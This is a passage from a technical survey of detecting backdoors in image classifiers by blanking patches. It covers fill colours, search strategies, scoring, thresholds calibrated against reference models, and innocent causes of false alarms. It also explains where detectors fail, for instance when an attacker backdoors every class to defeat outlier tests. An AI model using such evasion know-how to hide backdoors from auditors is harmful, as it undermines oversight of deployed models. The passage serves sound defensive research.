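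All this is reason to use several fills rather than one, and Jain and colleagues give another. They used LIME, a method that scores the importance of image regions by switching them off, with eight fill colours in turn. For the ResNet, the regions scored as most important agreed between colours hardly better than random choices would have, so which regions seem important can depend on the fill colour.

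Their eight colours are also convenient for the nulling test. They combine red, green and blue, each either fully on or fully off, so they include black, white and the yellow of a Post-it note. Adding the mean colour and a blur makes ten fills and raises the 6,400 single-patch runs of the running example to 64,000. A tester without enough compute for this could keep black, white, mean colour and blur, for 25,600 runs. The results for each fill should stay separate, because a jump with only one colour means something different from a jump with all of them. Each extra fill also makes a large jump more likely to occur by chance, and the threshold has to allow for this.

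### Searching patches, windows and groups

The search goes from cheap to expensive:

```
for each clean image x:
    base = model(x)
    for each fill f:
        for each set S of parts in the schedule:
            altered = x with S replaced by f
            record model(altered) - base, for every class

schedule:
    1. every single patch on the grid
    2. sliding windows of several sizes
    3. all pairs of patches, or random groups if pairs cost too much
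```

Windows are useful because a trigger may not line up with the tester's grid. A 4-by-4-pixel trigger that lies halfway between grid lines in both directions touches four patches, so filling any one of them covers only a quarter of the trigger. A window of the same size, moved two pixels at a time, will cover it exactly. Using several window sizes helps with triggers larger than a patch.

The table gives the number of runs for one fill. On the small images, the windows are 4, 8 and 16 pixels wide and move in steps of 2. On the large images, they are 16, 32 and 64 pixels wide and move in steps of 8.

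| Search | 32-pixel image, 4-pixel patches | The same for 100 images | 224-pixel image, 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patches | 64 | 6,400 | 196 |
| Sliding windows | 475 | 47,500 | 1,795 |
| All pairs | 2,016 | 201,600 | 19,110 |
| All triples | 41,664 | 4,166,400 | 1,235,780 |

The number of pairs among $n$ patches is $n(n-1)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of $n$. Testing every pair is manageable for small images, but for 100 images of 224 × 224 pixels it takes 1.9 million runs for each fill.

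A greedy search finds the single patch that causes the largest jump in confidence when nulled, keeps it nulled, and looks for the best second patch to null. This takes 64 + 63 = 127 runs per image, compared with 2,080 for all single patches and pairs. It works well when each patch in an effective pair has some effect alone, but can fail completely when neither does.

In a constructed example, the trigger consists of two white squares in opposite corners. One neuron in the network computes $\max(0,\,a+b-1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the respective corner is white and 0 otherwise. Its output is 0 with one white corner and 0.5 with both. If an output of 0.5 adds six points to the target's logit, whitening both corners raises the target's confidence from 18% to 99% in the three-class example used earlier, while whitening only one has no effect. The greedy search therefore starts with a patch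 in the middle of the object, where lost evidence produces a jump of 19 points. It then tries pairing that patch with every other patch, so it never whitens the two corners together.

Softmax can make a pair of patches hard to detect even when their effects on the logits add up. If the true class has a logit of 8 and the other two classes, including the target, have logits of 0, the target's confidence is 0.03%. One patch that adds 4 to the target's logit raises this to only 1.8%, which is easy to overlook, but two such patches together raise it to 50%. A greedy search should therefore rank patches by the change in the gap between two logits, which the tester can calculate from the confidences. This ranking helps the search find this pair, but it doesn't help with the first pair.

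Removing random groups of patches can reveal joint effects in fewer runs. A random group of eight patches out of 64 contains any particular pair with probability $\frac{8\cdot 7}{64\cdot 63}$, or one in 72. About 215 such groups give a 95% chance that at least one contains the pair, whereas testing every pair separately takes 2,016 runs. The tester can then split a suspicious group to find the patches responsible. This saves runs only if removing the other six patches does not hide the pair's effect.

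Another way to reduce the number of runs is to spread the pairs over the images. A backdoor that works on any picture can be found without trying every pair on every picture, and trying each pair on ten of the 100 images takes 20,160 runs.

It also makes sense to begin with neighbouring patches, since an 8 by 8 grid has only 112 pairs that share an edge. TopoTrigger, a trigger-inversion method from the research institute SRI described in the report by Reese and colleagues, favours triggers that form few connected pieces, which improved detection on models from two rounds of the programme. Removing neighbouring patches also leaves one solid hole, which should look less like a maze. Testing only neighbouring pairs will miss the two white corners.

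The best group size is an open question. *ProP* (Ren and Li, 2024) gives some support for strong disturbances. Ren and Li added heavy random noise inside every layer of a network and recorded which class it predicted. Backdoored networks chose the target class almost every time, whatever the input, while clean networks spread their predictions more evenly. The contrast was weaker in small networks. This result may not apply to removing patches, which is a different kind of disturbance. When half the patches were black, the predictions of Jain and colleagues' clean ResNet did collapse into a few classes. Groups of eight are a cautious starting point because they cover only an eighth of the picture.

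### The closest published precedent

The one-pixel signature of Huang and colleagues comes nearest to a search of this kind. It starts from a single default image, either one constant colour or the average of the training images, and alters one pixel at a time:

1. Choose a pixel and set it to each of 256 brightness values in turn, leaving the rest of the default image unchanged.
2. Run the model each time and note its confidence in every class.
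3. For each class, keep the highest confidence that any of the values produced.
4. Restore the pixel and go on to the next.

In symbols, the entry for class $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is

$$S_k(i,j)=\max_{v}\;p_k\big(I_{i,j,v}\big)$$

where $I_{i,j,v}$ is the default image with that pixel set to $v$. The result is one map per class, as large as the image. The paper describes the entries as the largest change in the prediction, although the formula keeps the highest confidence without subtracting that of the default image.

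Nulling replaces a pixel with something meant to be empty, while Huang and colleagues look for the value with the most influence. They would therefore try white on Gu and colleagues' dark corner pixel, whereas a tester using a black fill would never see the classifier respond to it. The two methods also use different backgrounds, since a nulled photograph is nearly complete and a black default image is missing everything except the pixel under test. The default image has little competing evidence to lose, so the signature mainly measures what a pixel can add.

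The researchers trained a second network to tell the signatures of clean models from those of backdoored ones, instead of setting a threshold by hand. For most image collections, they trained it on 300 clean models and 300 that they had backdoored, using random patches at random positions as triggers. They then tested it on 600 new models, half of them backdoored with small pictures of clothes, a type of trigger the network had not seen in training. For ImageNet, they used 100 clean and 100 backdoored models for training, and the same numbers for testing.

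| Models trained on | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 94.6% |
| German traffic signs | 88.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 88.7% |

*Neural Cleanse* was right in only 54% to 63% of cases on the same collections. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of models, since a table by Ren and Li lists 97% for *Neural Cleanse*. The same table lists the one-pixel signature's average accuracy as 95.72%, but that is its result for digits alone. The mean of its four figures is about 92%.

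The signatures of backdoored models had higher peaks and varied more from pixel to pixel than those of clean models. The highest value averaged 0.27 in clean models and 0.33 in backdoored ones for digits, 0.03 and 0.08 for traffic signs, and 0.07 and 0.90 for ImageNet. The large ImageNet difference seems inconsistent with the paper's remark that complex image collections show smaller differences.

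The main limitation is that training the detector takes many models, both clean and backdoored. Huang and colleagues show that the number can be reduced to 25 of each kind for digits, but traffic signs took 175. When they treated each class's map as a separate training example, 15 models of each kind gave the accuracy that had previously taken 300. Accuracy fell to between 77% and 85% when the detector was tested on digit classifiers with an architecture that was not in its training set.

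Ren and Li criticise the method as exhaustive and inefficient. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels it takes 262,144 runs, about 41 times as many as nulling every patch once in all 100 images of the running example. But it needs only one default image and no clean photographs. For colour pictures the method changes all three channels together, which keeps the number of runs down but seems to confine the search to shades of grey, so it would not try a yellow pixel.

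They also compared default images and found that black and the average picture both worked well. They preferred black because it requires no data. The comparison used one clean and one backdoored digit classifier, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

Nulling could also be done with many values in one place. Trying ten fills on each of 64 patches is a coarse version of this, with larger parts, fewer values and real photographs as the background.

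### Using attribution maps to narrow the search

An attribution map estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a model's score for a class, usually the class the model chose. For a clean photograph, it is more interesting to map which parts push the model towards a class it did not choose. Sikka and colleagues call this a counterfactual attribution.

Their detector looks at the neurons in the last layer before the logits:

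1. For a class $k$, compute how much each neuron contributes to $k$ on clean images, and average over the images.
2. Rank the neurons. Those with a consistently high contribution to $k$ are the suspects, which they call "ghost neurons".
3. Force the suspects to a high activation, twice the maximum found in that layer, a few more at a time, and record the model's accuracy.
4. Repeat for every class, and give the accuracy curves to a network trained on known clean and backdoored models.

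In a backdoored model, accuracy drops sharply after a few neurons are excited, because exciting them has much the same effect as showing the trigger. Accuracy declines more gradually in a clean model. The method can start from clean images because the neurons that respond to the trigger also respond to ordinary features of the target class.

Sikka and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. One version of the detector reached 0.95 on digit classifiers and 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72 on the first, second and third rounds of the IARPA programme. On subsets of the second round's models, another version reached 0.83 when the triggers were polygons but only 0.65 when they were photo filters. The number of classes the trigger affected mattered even more, with an AUC of 0.95 when the trigger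 worked on every class and 0.55 when it worked on only one.

This requires full access to the network and doesn't involve nulling pixels, but it suggests that clean images contain usable hints about the target class. Two attribution studies in the report by Reese and colleagues suggest something similar, though neither concerns image classifiers. The SRI team computed how strongly each input affected the decisions of game-playing agents. On clean observations, backdoored agents lacked the negative contributions that kept clean agents from walking into lava, and a classifier trained on these patterns reached an AUC of 0.99, or 0.98 in new environments. The Boston University team reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on detectors of malicious PDF files. For image classifiers, SRI's methods in the same chapter include TopoTrigger and a detector that looks for loops among neurons that fire together.

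The Boston University section also explains integrated gradients, a common way to compute such maps. For the logit of class $k$ and a baseline image $b$, the contribution of pixel $i$ is

$$A_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The baseline used to compute an attribution map stands for "nothing there", so it is a fill value, and the team warns that the results depend strongly on it. A tester who uses an attribution map therefore still has to choose a fill.

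For nulling, a plain gradient may work better, because the tester wants to know what a particular fill would do. The approximation from the previous section, $\sum_i g_i^{(k)}(f_i-x_i)$ summed over the pixels of a patch, estimates the change in a logit without running the altered image. In the running example, 1,000 gradient calculations (100 images times ten classes) give estimates for every patch with every fill. The tester can then run only the five most promising combinations of patch and fill for each image and class, which takes at most 5,000 runs instead of 64,000.

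Without access to gradients, a tester can use the single-patch results to choose which patches to pair. Pairing only the ten patches that most raise the classifier's confidence in a class leaves 45 pairs per image instead of 2,016.

Like greedy search, either shortcut can miss parts that matter only in combination. The neuron that activates only when two corners are white has zero gradient when neither is white, so both corners appear irrelevant. Some of the budget should therefore go to groups chosen at random rather than from the map. The same selection should also be repeated separately for each reference model, because comparing the most promising patches in the suspect model with average patches in clean ones would make almost any model look backdoored.

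## Scoring the changes and setting a threshold

In the running example, nulling every patch once gives the tester 64,000 changes in confidence, and pairs of patches and extra fills add many more. To reach a verdict, the tester has to reduce these to one number per model. How they do that, and what they compare the number with, largely determines how often they flag a clean model as backdoored.

### Measuring a jump

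Write $x^{(S)}$ for the image $x$ with a set $S$ of components nulled. The jump for class $c$ is

$$\Delta_c(x,S)=p_c\big(x^{(S)}\big)-p_c(x)$$

This is the earlier definition applied to a set instead of a single component. The fill counts as part of the set, so blanking the same patch in white and in black gives two different sets.

Recording only the confidence of the top class can be badly misleading. In a constructed example, two classes share all the confidence, and a white patch adds 4 to the target class's logit in each of two images. If the image already belongs to the target class with a confidence of 0.98, the patch raises this to 0.9996, a gain of about two percentage points. If it belongs to the other class, the target's confidence rises from 0.02 to 0.53, a gain of 51 points. The top confidence in this second image falls from 0.98 to 0.53, because the target replaces the other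 class at the top with a lower confidence. TRODO can use top confidence because Mirzaei and colleagues start from out-of-distribution images, which leave it room to rise.

There are two ways round the ceiling at 1. One is to score a class only on images from other classes, where its confidence usually starts near zero. The other is to measure the logit margin, which is how far a class's logit lies above the highest of the others:

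$$m_c(x)=z_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}z_k(x)=\ln\frac{p_c(x)}{\max_{k\neq c}p_k(x)}$$

The second form needs only the confidences. In the example, the patch raises the target's margin by 4 on both images.

The margin also has two problems. It rises by about 4.6 when a class goes from a confidence of 0.0001% to 0.01%, even though that change is unimportant. And a service that rounds its confidences to three decimals will return many zeros, whose logarithm is undefined. The margin is therefore more useful for ranking patches during the search, while confidence is better for the final score.

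### One score per class

A backdoor should send many different pictures to the same class for the same reason. The class score looks for exactly this. For each set $S$, the tester counts how many images from other classes end up in class $c$ with a confidence of at least 0.9, and then keeps the set with the highest share:

$$s_c=\max_{S}\;\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\mathbf{1}\big[p_c(x^{(S)})\ge 0.9\big]$$

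$X_c$ contains the clean images from other classes that the model does not already assign to $c$. Images it already misclassifies as $c$ are excluded because they would count for nearly every set. The bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. In the running example, 90 images come from other classes, so if whitening the bottom right corner makes the model assign 55 of them to class 7, that class scores 0.61.

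The order of the two operations matters because choosing the best set separately for each image, and then taking the share of images for which any set worked, can give a clean model a high score. Suppose that in a clean model every combination of image and patch has a 1% chance of producing a confident answer of class 7, independently of the others. With 64 patches, the chance that at least one works on a given image is $1-0.99^{64}$, so the model would score about 0.47. If all images have to share the same patch, the best of the 64 will usually work on three or four images out of 90, a score of about 0.04.

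The shared set works well when the fill resembles the trigger, since the same white corner should then work on almost any picture. It works less well for lost evidence, because the evidence for the true class lies in a different place in each photograph. A tester who cares about lost evidence could add a score that picks the best set for each image, provided they calibrate it the same way.

The cutoff of 0.9 is also a choice, and it excludes the jump to 45% in the running example from the score. Using the average jump instead of a count would include weaker effects. It is also closer to the argument about the ideal classifier, whose average confidence in a class doesn't change. But an odd fill colour could also raise confidence by a few points on every image. In ProP, Ren and Li count predictions without a confidence cutoff because they assume the target class takes up an unusually large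 part of the model's output space.

The model's overall score is the highest class score, $T=\max_c s_c$. What remains is to decide how high is too high.

### A fixed cutoff

The simplest rule is to flag any model that scores above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.5. This rule needs no other models and no statistics, but a cutoff that suits one task can be useless for another. In Huang and colleagues' one-pixel signatures, even the clean digit classifiers had much higher peaks on average than the backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, so a cutoff low enough to catch the backdoored traffic-sign classifiers would also flag most of the clean digit classifiers.

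It is also hard to set a threshold for the noise-based score in *CBD*. In a ten-class problem, a model that noise did not disturb at all would score 0.1, but a group of clean house-number classifiers averaged 0.445, with a standard deviation of 0.125. If those scores were normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.5 would flag about a third of the clean models.

Researchers who compare detectors often choose the cutoff after scoring the models. For K-Arm and MNTD, two rival methods that need a manual threshold, the CBD paper used the value that caught the most backdoored models while flagging 5% of the clean ones. The paper rightly calls this supervision unrealistic, since a tester with one suspect model has no labelled collection of models for choosing a cutoff.

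### Looking for an outlier among the classes

An attacker usually targets one class, so the tester can check whether the highest class score is unusually high compared with the scores of the other classes.

The usual tool is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. It is the median distance of the scores from their own median, and a single extreme value hardly affects it. The anomaly index of class $c$ is

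$$A_c=\frac{|s_c-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

For a normal distribution, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the index counts standard deviations from the median.

In a constructed example, ten classes have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.61. The median is 0.035, halfway between the fifth and sixth scores. The distances from the median are 0.005 (four times), 0.015 (three times), 0.025 (twice) and 0.575, and their median is 0.015. The class scoring 0.61 has an index of $0.575/(1.4826\times0.015)$, or about 26, and the class scoring 0.06 has an index of about 1.1.

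In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues used this test to look for a class with an unusually small reconstructed trigger. They flagged any class with an index above 2 on the small side, reasoning that such a value has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. This probability applies to one class at a time. If a clean model's scores are normally distributed, each class has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2 on the small side, and with ten classes the chance that at least one does is about 21%.

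The false alarms are in keeping with this. One of their face-recognition models had 1,283 classes, and the test wrongly flagged 23 of them along with the real target. Wang and colleagues read these as classes that really are more vulnerable than the rest, and thought the warning useful. But 2.3% of 1,283 is about 29, so chance alone would account for them. All the clean models in their own experiments stayed below 2. In the experiments for *CBD*, the same detector flagged 20% of clean models on traffic signs, 40% on house numbers and 20% on CIFAR-10. (These are a rival team's runs, which is a reason for some caution.)

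The nulling score is a share of images, so unlike trigger size, it may be exactly zero for most classes in a model without a backdoor. The MAD is then also zero, so a class that gained one image out of 90 gets an infinite index. The tester needs to set a minimum value for the MAD, such as the share that one image represents.

The test cannot work with two classes. The median lies halfway between the two scores, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Both classes therefore always have an index of $1/1.4826$, or 0.67, even if one scores 0.01 and the other 0.99. The test is hardly better with three classes, as in the traffic-sign models of *BadNets*. The MAD is then the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring scores, so the top class's index exceeds 2 whenever the upper gap is at least about three times the lower one. If three clean scores fell at random between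 0 and 1, that would happen a quarter of the time.

The test also fails when many classes are targets. Suppose four of the ten classes in the constructed list score about 0.6. The median is still 0.035, and the four stand out with indices of about 19. With five such classes, the median moves to about 0.3, the MAD becomes nearly as large, and every index drops to about 0.7. An attacker can cause this deliberately. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a backdoor into every class might defeat any detector that looks for an outlier among the classes.

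### Fitting a distribution to the other classes

A more formal version of the outlier test fits a probability distribution to the other classes' scores and calculates how likely the top score would be under it. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) does this with the logit margin and uses no photographs. For each class, it starts from 30 random images and uses the model's gradients to find the input with the largest possible margin for that class. That margin is the class's score.

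They argue from a linear model, in which the logit of class $k$ is the product $w_k\cdot x$. Suppose training has left every training image with a margin of at least $\tau$ for its label. A clean image $x$ from class $s$ then satisfies $(w_s-w_t)\cdot x\ge\tau$. The copy with the trigger $v$ added has the target label $t$, so it satisfies $(w_t-w_s)\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau$. Adding the two gives

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v\ge 2\tau$$

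The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the true class and then give the target class the same lead, which takes twice the margin. This comparison covers only the minimum values, and ordinary features could exceed their minimum by more than the trigger exceeds its own. For deep networks, the support comes from experiments.

To reach a verdict, Wang and colleagues leave out the highest score $r_{\max}$, fit a gamma distribution $H_0$ to the others, and compute

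$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

for $K$ classes. They flag the model if $p$ is below 0.05. The exponent allows for the fact that $r_{\max}$ is the highest of several scores. In a ten-class model, a score that a single class would exceed 1% of the time gives $p=1-0.99^9$, or 8.6%, which is not enough to flag the model.

In theory 5% of clean models should fall below 0.05. The results for CIFAR-10 were different:

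| Cutoff for $p$ | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to the fit, which uses only nine scores when there are ten classes. Leaving out the highest score probably contributes. In a clean model, that score comes from the same distribution as the rest, so omitting it makes the fitted distribution too narrow. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the test flagged none of their 30 clean models.

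They also tested a case where the outlier test fails, using ten CIFAR-10 models in which every class was the target for one other class. This left no untargeted classes to fit, so they compared the models' margins with those of ten clean models instead. The margins still separated the two groups almost perfectly. For false-alarm rates up to 25%, the area under the detection curve was 0.247 out of a maximum of 0.25.

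Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025), in *No Trust Issues Here*, adapted MM-BD for the Rayan AI Contest, a competition run by Sharif University of Technology. Their program had one minute per model and a small set of clean images, 1% of the training data. The method has four steps:

1. Enlarge some clean images to 128 by 128 pixels and run them through the first block of the network.
2. Treat the resulting activations as adjustable, and change them in 100 steps to make the model as confident as possible in a given class. The score also has a penalty for activating other classes.
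3. Repeat for every class, leave out the highest score, and fit an exponential distribution to the rest.
4. Flag the model if the highest score has a p-value below 0.08 under that distribution.

This method was right for 78% of the models in the private test set and came second, one point behind the winner. The original MM-BD reportedly scored about 60%, well below the results in its own paper.

The cutoff of 0.08 does not imply a false-alarm rate of 8%, because the p-value that Nafisi and colleagues describe for the top score has no counterpart to MM-BD's exponent. If the scores of a clean ten-class model were exponential, the p-value of the highest would fall below 0.08 in $1-0.92^{10}$, or 57%, of cases. A detector with that many false alarms is unlikely to have reached 78% unless the test set contained few clean models, so the scores of clean models are probably less spread out than the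 exponential distribution implies. The team tried every distribution in a standard software library and kept the one that best separated clean from backdoored models. The exponential fit is therefore part of a tuned rule, and there is no reason to expect 0.08 to suit the scores from nulling.

### Comparing with reference models

The third kind of threshold comes from the reference models. The tester computes the overall score $T$ for each of $n$ such models and counts how many score at least as high as the suspect. The conformal p-value is

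$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: T_i\ge T\}}{n+1}$$

This reasoning holds whatever the shape of the distribution. If the suspect is clean and comes from the same process as the reference models, it is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ models, so the chance that it ranks first is $1/(n+1)$. The 1 in the numerator counts the suspect itself.

The smallest possible value is therefore 0.05 with 19 reference models and 0.01 with 99. With ten it is 0.09, so a tester who wants at most 5% false alarms could never flag anything. The p-value also ignores distance. If the 19 reference models score between 0.05 and 0.14, suspects with 0.15 and 0.61 both get 0.05, although the second result is far more striking, so it makes sense to report the scores as well. (A p-value of 0.05 is also not a 5% probability that the model is clean, which depends on how common backdoored models are.)

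The 5% is an average over all the sets of reference models the tester might have drawn. If a particular set of 19 happens to contain only low scorers, its false-alarm rate is higher. The chance that the rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about one in seven. With 99 reference models and the same 5% cutoff, that chance is about one in forty.

A reference model only has to react to the test roughly as a clean model would, so it doesn't have to be good enough to deploy. The tester may be able to train such models on a modest amount of data. MM-BD and CBD both rule out clean models that are good enough to deploy, because a company that had them would use one instead of the suspect model.

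### Shadow models and the CBD certificate

The shadow models in *CBD* are of this kind. They have the suspect's architecture, and in most of the experiments the team trained 100 of them on 5,000 clean images. The score, called the local dominant probability, starts with one clean image $x_k$ from each of the $K$ classes. The tester adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to each image 1,024 times and records the share of answers that go to each class. These shares form a list $\mathbf{p}(x_k)$. The score is the largest entry in the average list:

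$$s=\max_c\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_c(x_k)$$

If every noisy image stays in its own class, each of the $K$ classes gets an equal share of the answers and the score is $1/K$. In a constructed ten-class example, the noise sends 30% of the answers for the other nine images to class 7, while class 7's own image stays in class 7. The score is then $(9\times0.3+1)/10 = 0.37$.

CBD chose the noise strength without using the suspect model, raising it until the shadow models gave the original class in fewer than 10% of their answers. A tester who removes patches could choose how many to remove in the same way, using only the reference models.

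CBD's p-value leaves out the 1 in the numerator, so it can reach zero even with ten shadow models, but it also raises more false alarms. CBD also lets the tester discard the highest shadow scores as outliers, because poorly trained shadow models sometimes score unusually high. The following results show the effect of discarding them with 100 shadow models and a nominal rate of 5%. The detection rate is an average over three types of trigger on traffic signs, house numbers and CIFAR-10. The bound is the average theoretical limit from the CBD theorem.

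| Highest shadow scores discarded | Backdoored models detected | Clean CIFAR-10 models flagged | Average bound on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 0% | 6% |
| 10 of 100 | 86.1% | 20% | 15% |
| 20 of 100 | 88.9% | 25% | 25% |

The trimming explains the last row. After it, a suspect has to score higher than only 76 of the 100 shadow models, and about a quarter of clean models would do so if they resembled the shadow models. On traffic signs and house numbers, the test flagged no clean models in any row. Properly trained clean models tend to score lower than shadow models, which have seen less data, so the threshold is cautious. When the team cut the shadow models' training data to 100 images per class, the detection rate for small patch triggers on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 35%, with 20 scores discarded in both cases, and the false alarm rate fell from 25% to zero. Weak reference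 models therefore make CBD miss more backdoors. It is unknown whether they would have the same effect under nulling, since a poorly trained network might react either more or less to blanked patches than a good one.

CBD also comes with a certificate, a condition under which the method is sure to catch an attack. Let $\delta$ be the size of the change that the trigger makes to an image (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), $\pi$ the share of noisy triggered images that still go to the target class, in the worst case among the $K$ images, and $h$ the threshold from the shadow models. Detection is certain if

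$$\delta<\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-h)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The idea is that a clean image lies at most $\delta$ away from its triggered copy. If noise around the copy nearly always leads to the target class, and the distance is small compared with the noise, then noise around the clean image must often lead there too, which pushes the score above $h$.

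With the illustrative values $\sigma=1$, $h=0.4$ and $\pi=0.95$, the certificate covers triggers up to a size of 1.9. If $\pi$ is only 0.7, the limit drops to 0.78. A white three-by-three-pixel square on a black corner of a colour picture has a size of $\sqrt{27}$, or 5.2, which is far above both limits. The certificate is therefore strongest for faint triggers. For random patterns no larger than 0.75, it covered up to 98% of attacks on traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, 84% on house numbers and 40% on TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. These are the best results across the settings the team tried. For small patches on traffic signs, it covered between 5% and 15% of attacks, although the method detected 75% to 90% of them.

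Nulling has no such certificate because the proof depends on noise that spreads in all directions around the image, whereas a nulled patch is one fixed change. Even for CBD, the certificate describes attacks and cannot show that a particular model is free of backdoors, because the tester does not know $\delta$ or $\pi$.

A tester could also train reference models that contain backdoors. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer authority that orders a model from a training service, as a mystery shopper would, to check whether the service hides backdoors in its models. The backdoors they study are triggered by natural images of an unrelated kind, with no fixed pattern. The authority knows the training data and procedure, and trains fewer than 30 models itself, half of them clean and half backdoored. It scores a suspect model by its median distance from the clean ones and picks the threshold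 that maximises Youden's J, which is the detection rate plus the share of clean models passed, minus one. A threshold that catches 90% of the backdoored models and passes 95% of the clean ones has a J of 0.85. Training backdoored models lets the tester estimate misses as well as false alarms, but only for the kinds of backdoor they thought to train. Youden's J also gives both error rates equal weight, which may not suit a buyer for whom a missed backdoor is much worse than a false alarm.

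### Many masks, one threshold

The search tries many masks, and each is another chance for a clean model to look guilty. Suppose the tester sets a threshold for each mask separately, strict enough that a clean model exceeds it only 0.1% of the time. If the masks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among $M$ masks is $1-0.999^M$:

| Search | Masks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
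| Single patches, one fill | 64 | 6% |
| Single patches, ten fills | 640 | 47% |
| All pairs, one fill | 2,016 | 87% |

Real masks are not independent, because neighbouring patches have similar effects and all the masks use the same images. The true figures are probably lower, but measuring how much lower requires running clean models.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of masks. For 2,016 pairs and an overall rate of 5%, the p-value threshold for each mask would be about 0.0025%. A conformal p-value can be that small only with more than 40,000 reference models.

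It is far cheaper to calibrate the end result. The tester

1. fixes the images, fills, masks, confidence cutoff and score before running the suspect;
2. runs the complete search on every reference model, including any step that picks promising patches;
3. keeps a single number for each model, the maximum $T$ over all masks and classes;
4. runs the same search on the suspect and computes one conformal p-value from its maximum.

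The reference models have as many opportunities as the suspect to produce a high score by chance, so a larger search raises their maxima and therefore the threshold. The threshold needs no further correction for the size of the search and no assumption of independence. It also accounts for the choice among classes, because a class that is naturally easy to recognise can raise the maximum in the reference models as well as in the suspect.

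The anomaly index can replace $T$ in the same procedure. The tester computes the highest index for each reference model and uses those values, instead of the conventional 2, to set the threshold. This keeps the advantage of comparing each class with the others in the same model, but it doesn't help when there are only two classes, because every model then has an index of 0.67.

The test's computing time comes from running each model many times. In the running example, nulling single patches with four fills takes 25,600 runs per model, or 512,000 for the suspect and 19 reference models together. Nulling all pairs of patches with one fill takes about four million runs across the same 20 models. For networks this small, training the 19 reference models may well take longer than testing them.

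The first step of the procedure is the easiest to violate. If the tester finds nothing at a confidence of 0.9, then tries 0.8, and then the average jump, each extra attempt gives the tested model another chance to be flagged that the reference models did not have. The tester can legitimately use the best of the three results only by putting the three scores on a common scale and also taking the best of the three for every reference model.

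## False alarms and how to check a flagged model

Suppose the classifier in the running example has failed the test. When the bottom right corner is whitened, it assigns 55 of the 90 images from other classes to class 7, while none of the 19 reference models scores above 0.14. The tester now has a suspected target class, a patch and a fill colour, but has not yet shown that there is a backdoor. A clean model can react the same way for several reasons, most of which leave signs the tester can look for.

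### Innocent causes of a jump

The fill may resemble an object or background from one of the classes. If class 7 were "envelope", a white square would be reasonable evidence for it. Jain and colleagues found the same effect when a ResNet classified half-blackened images as "crossword puzzle". In such cases, the jump in confidence depends on the fill colour, tends to grow with the size of the patch, and appears in other clean models trained on the same classes. Dependence on colour alone doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a model backdoored with a white trigger would also respond to white and not to black.

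An experiment in the report by Reese and colleagues gives some idea of how often plain patches act like triggers. They took models from round 11 of the IARPA programme, which classify traffic signs placed on background scenes, and covered part of each picture with a black square, random noise or a sign from outside the model's classes. They then measured the attack success rate. On the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size. On the sign itself, black patches had a higher success rate than the other two. Even small black patches had a fairly high success rate in some cases, while small noise patches almost never exceeded 10%. A jump in confidence from covering the object is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than a jump from covering an empty corner.

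The removed part may also have been a distraction. For example, a model might label a photograph of a dog behind a large ball as "ball" until the tester covers the ball. Its confidence in "dog" then jumps, as it should. A person can usually spot this by looking at what remains visible. The jump also occurs with almost any fill, and in only a few images. Because the class score requires one patch to work on many images, distractions should seldom set off an alarm unless the images share a layout, such as one with a watermark always in the same corner.

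Poor calibration, a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, is harder to see in a picture. Many networks are overconfident, which enlarges jumps in confidence. Suppose that nulling a patch changes the logits of two classes, so that the first class no longer leads by 1 and the second does. Confidence in the second class rises from 27% to 73%. In a model whose logits are five times as large, it rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, and the image now counts towards a score with a cutoff of 0.9.

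An overconfident model shows large jumps in many classes at once. The usual correction is to divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean images. The tester can do this without seeing the logits, because the differences between them can be calculated from the confidences. A single temperature leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so unlike the fitted correction of Sridhar and colleagues, it cannot hide a drift towards one class. The reference models need the same correction.

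### Classes that are easy to recognise

Some classes have such distinctive features that almost any probe gives extreme values for them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) describes two errors this causes in detectors that look for an outlier among the classes. In a clean model, the distinctive class stands out and raises a false alarm. In a backdoored model, it may score as high as the target class, which then no longer stands out.

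The proposed remedy uses the fact that the target class's score comes from both its ordinary features and the trigger, while other classes' scores come only from ordinary features. If a detector suppresses the ordinary features of the class it is examining, little of that class's score should remain unless it is the target.

They explain why with a linear classifier, in which the logit of class $k$ for an input $y$ is $w_k\cdot y$, and training builds $w_k$ as a weighted sum of the class's own training images. An input at right angles to all those images has a logit of zero, however distinctive the class is. The target class has an extra term from the triggered images:

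$$w_t = w_t^{\text{clean}} + b_\perp$$

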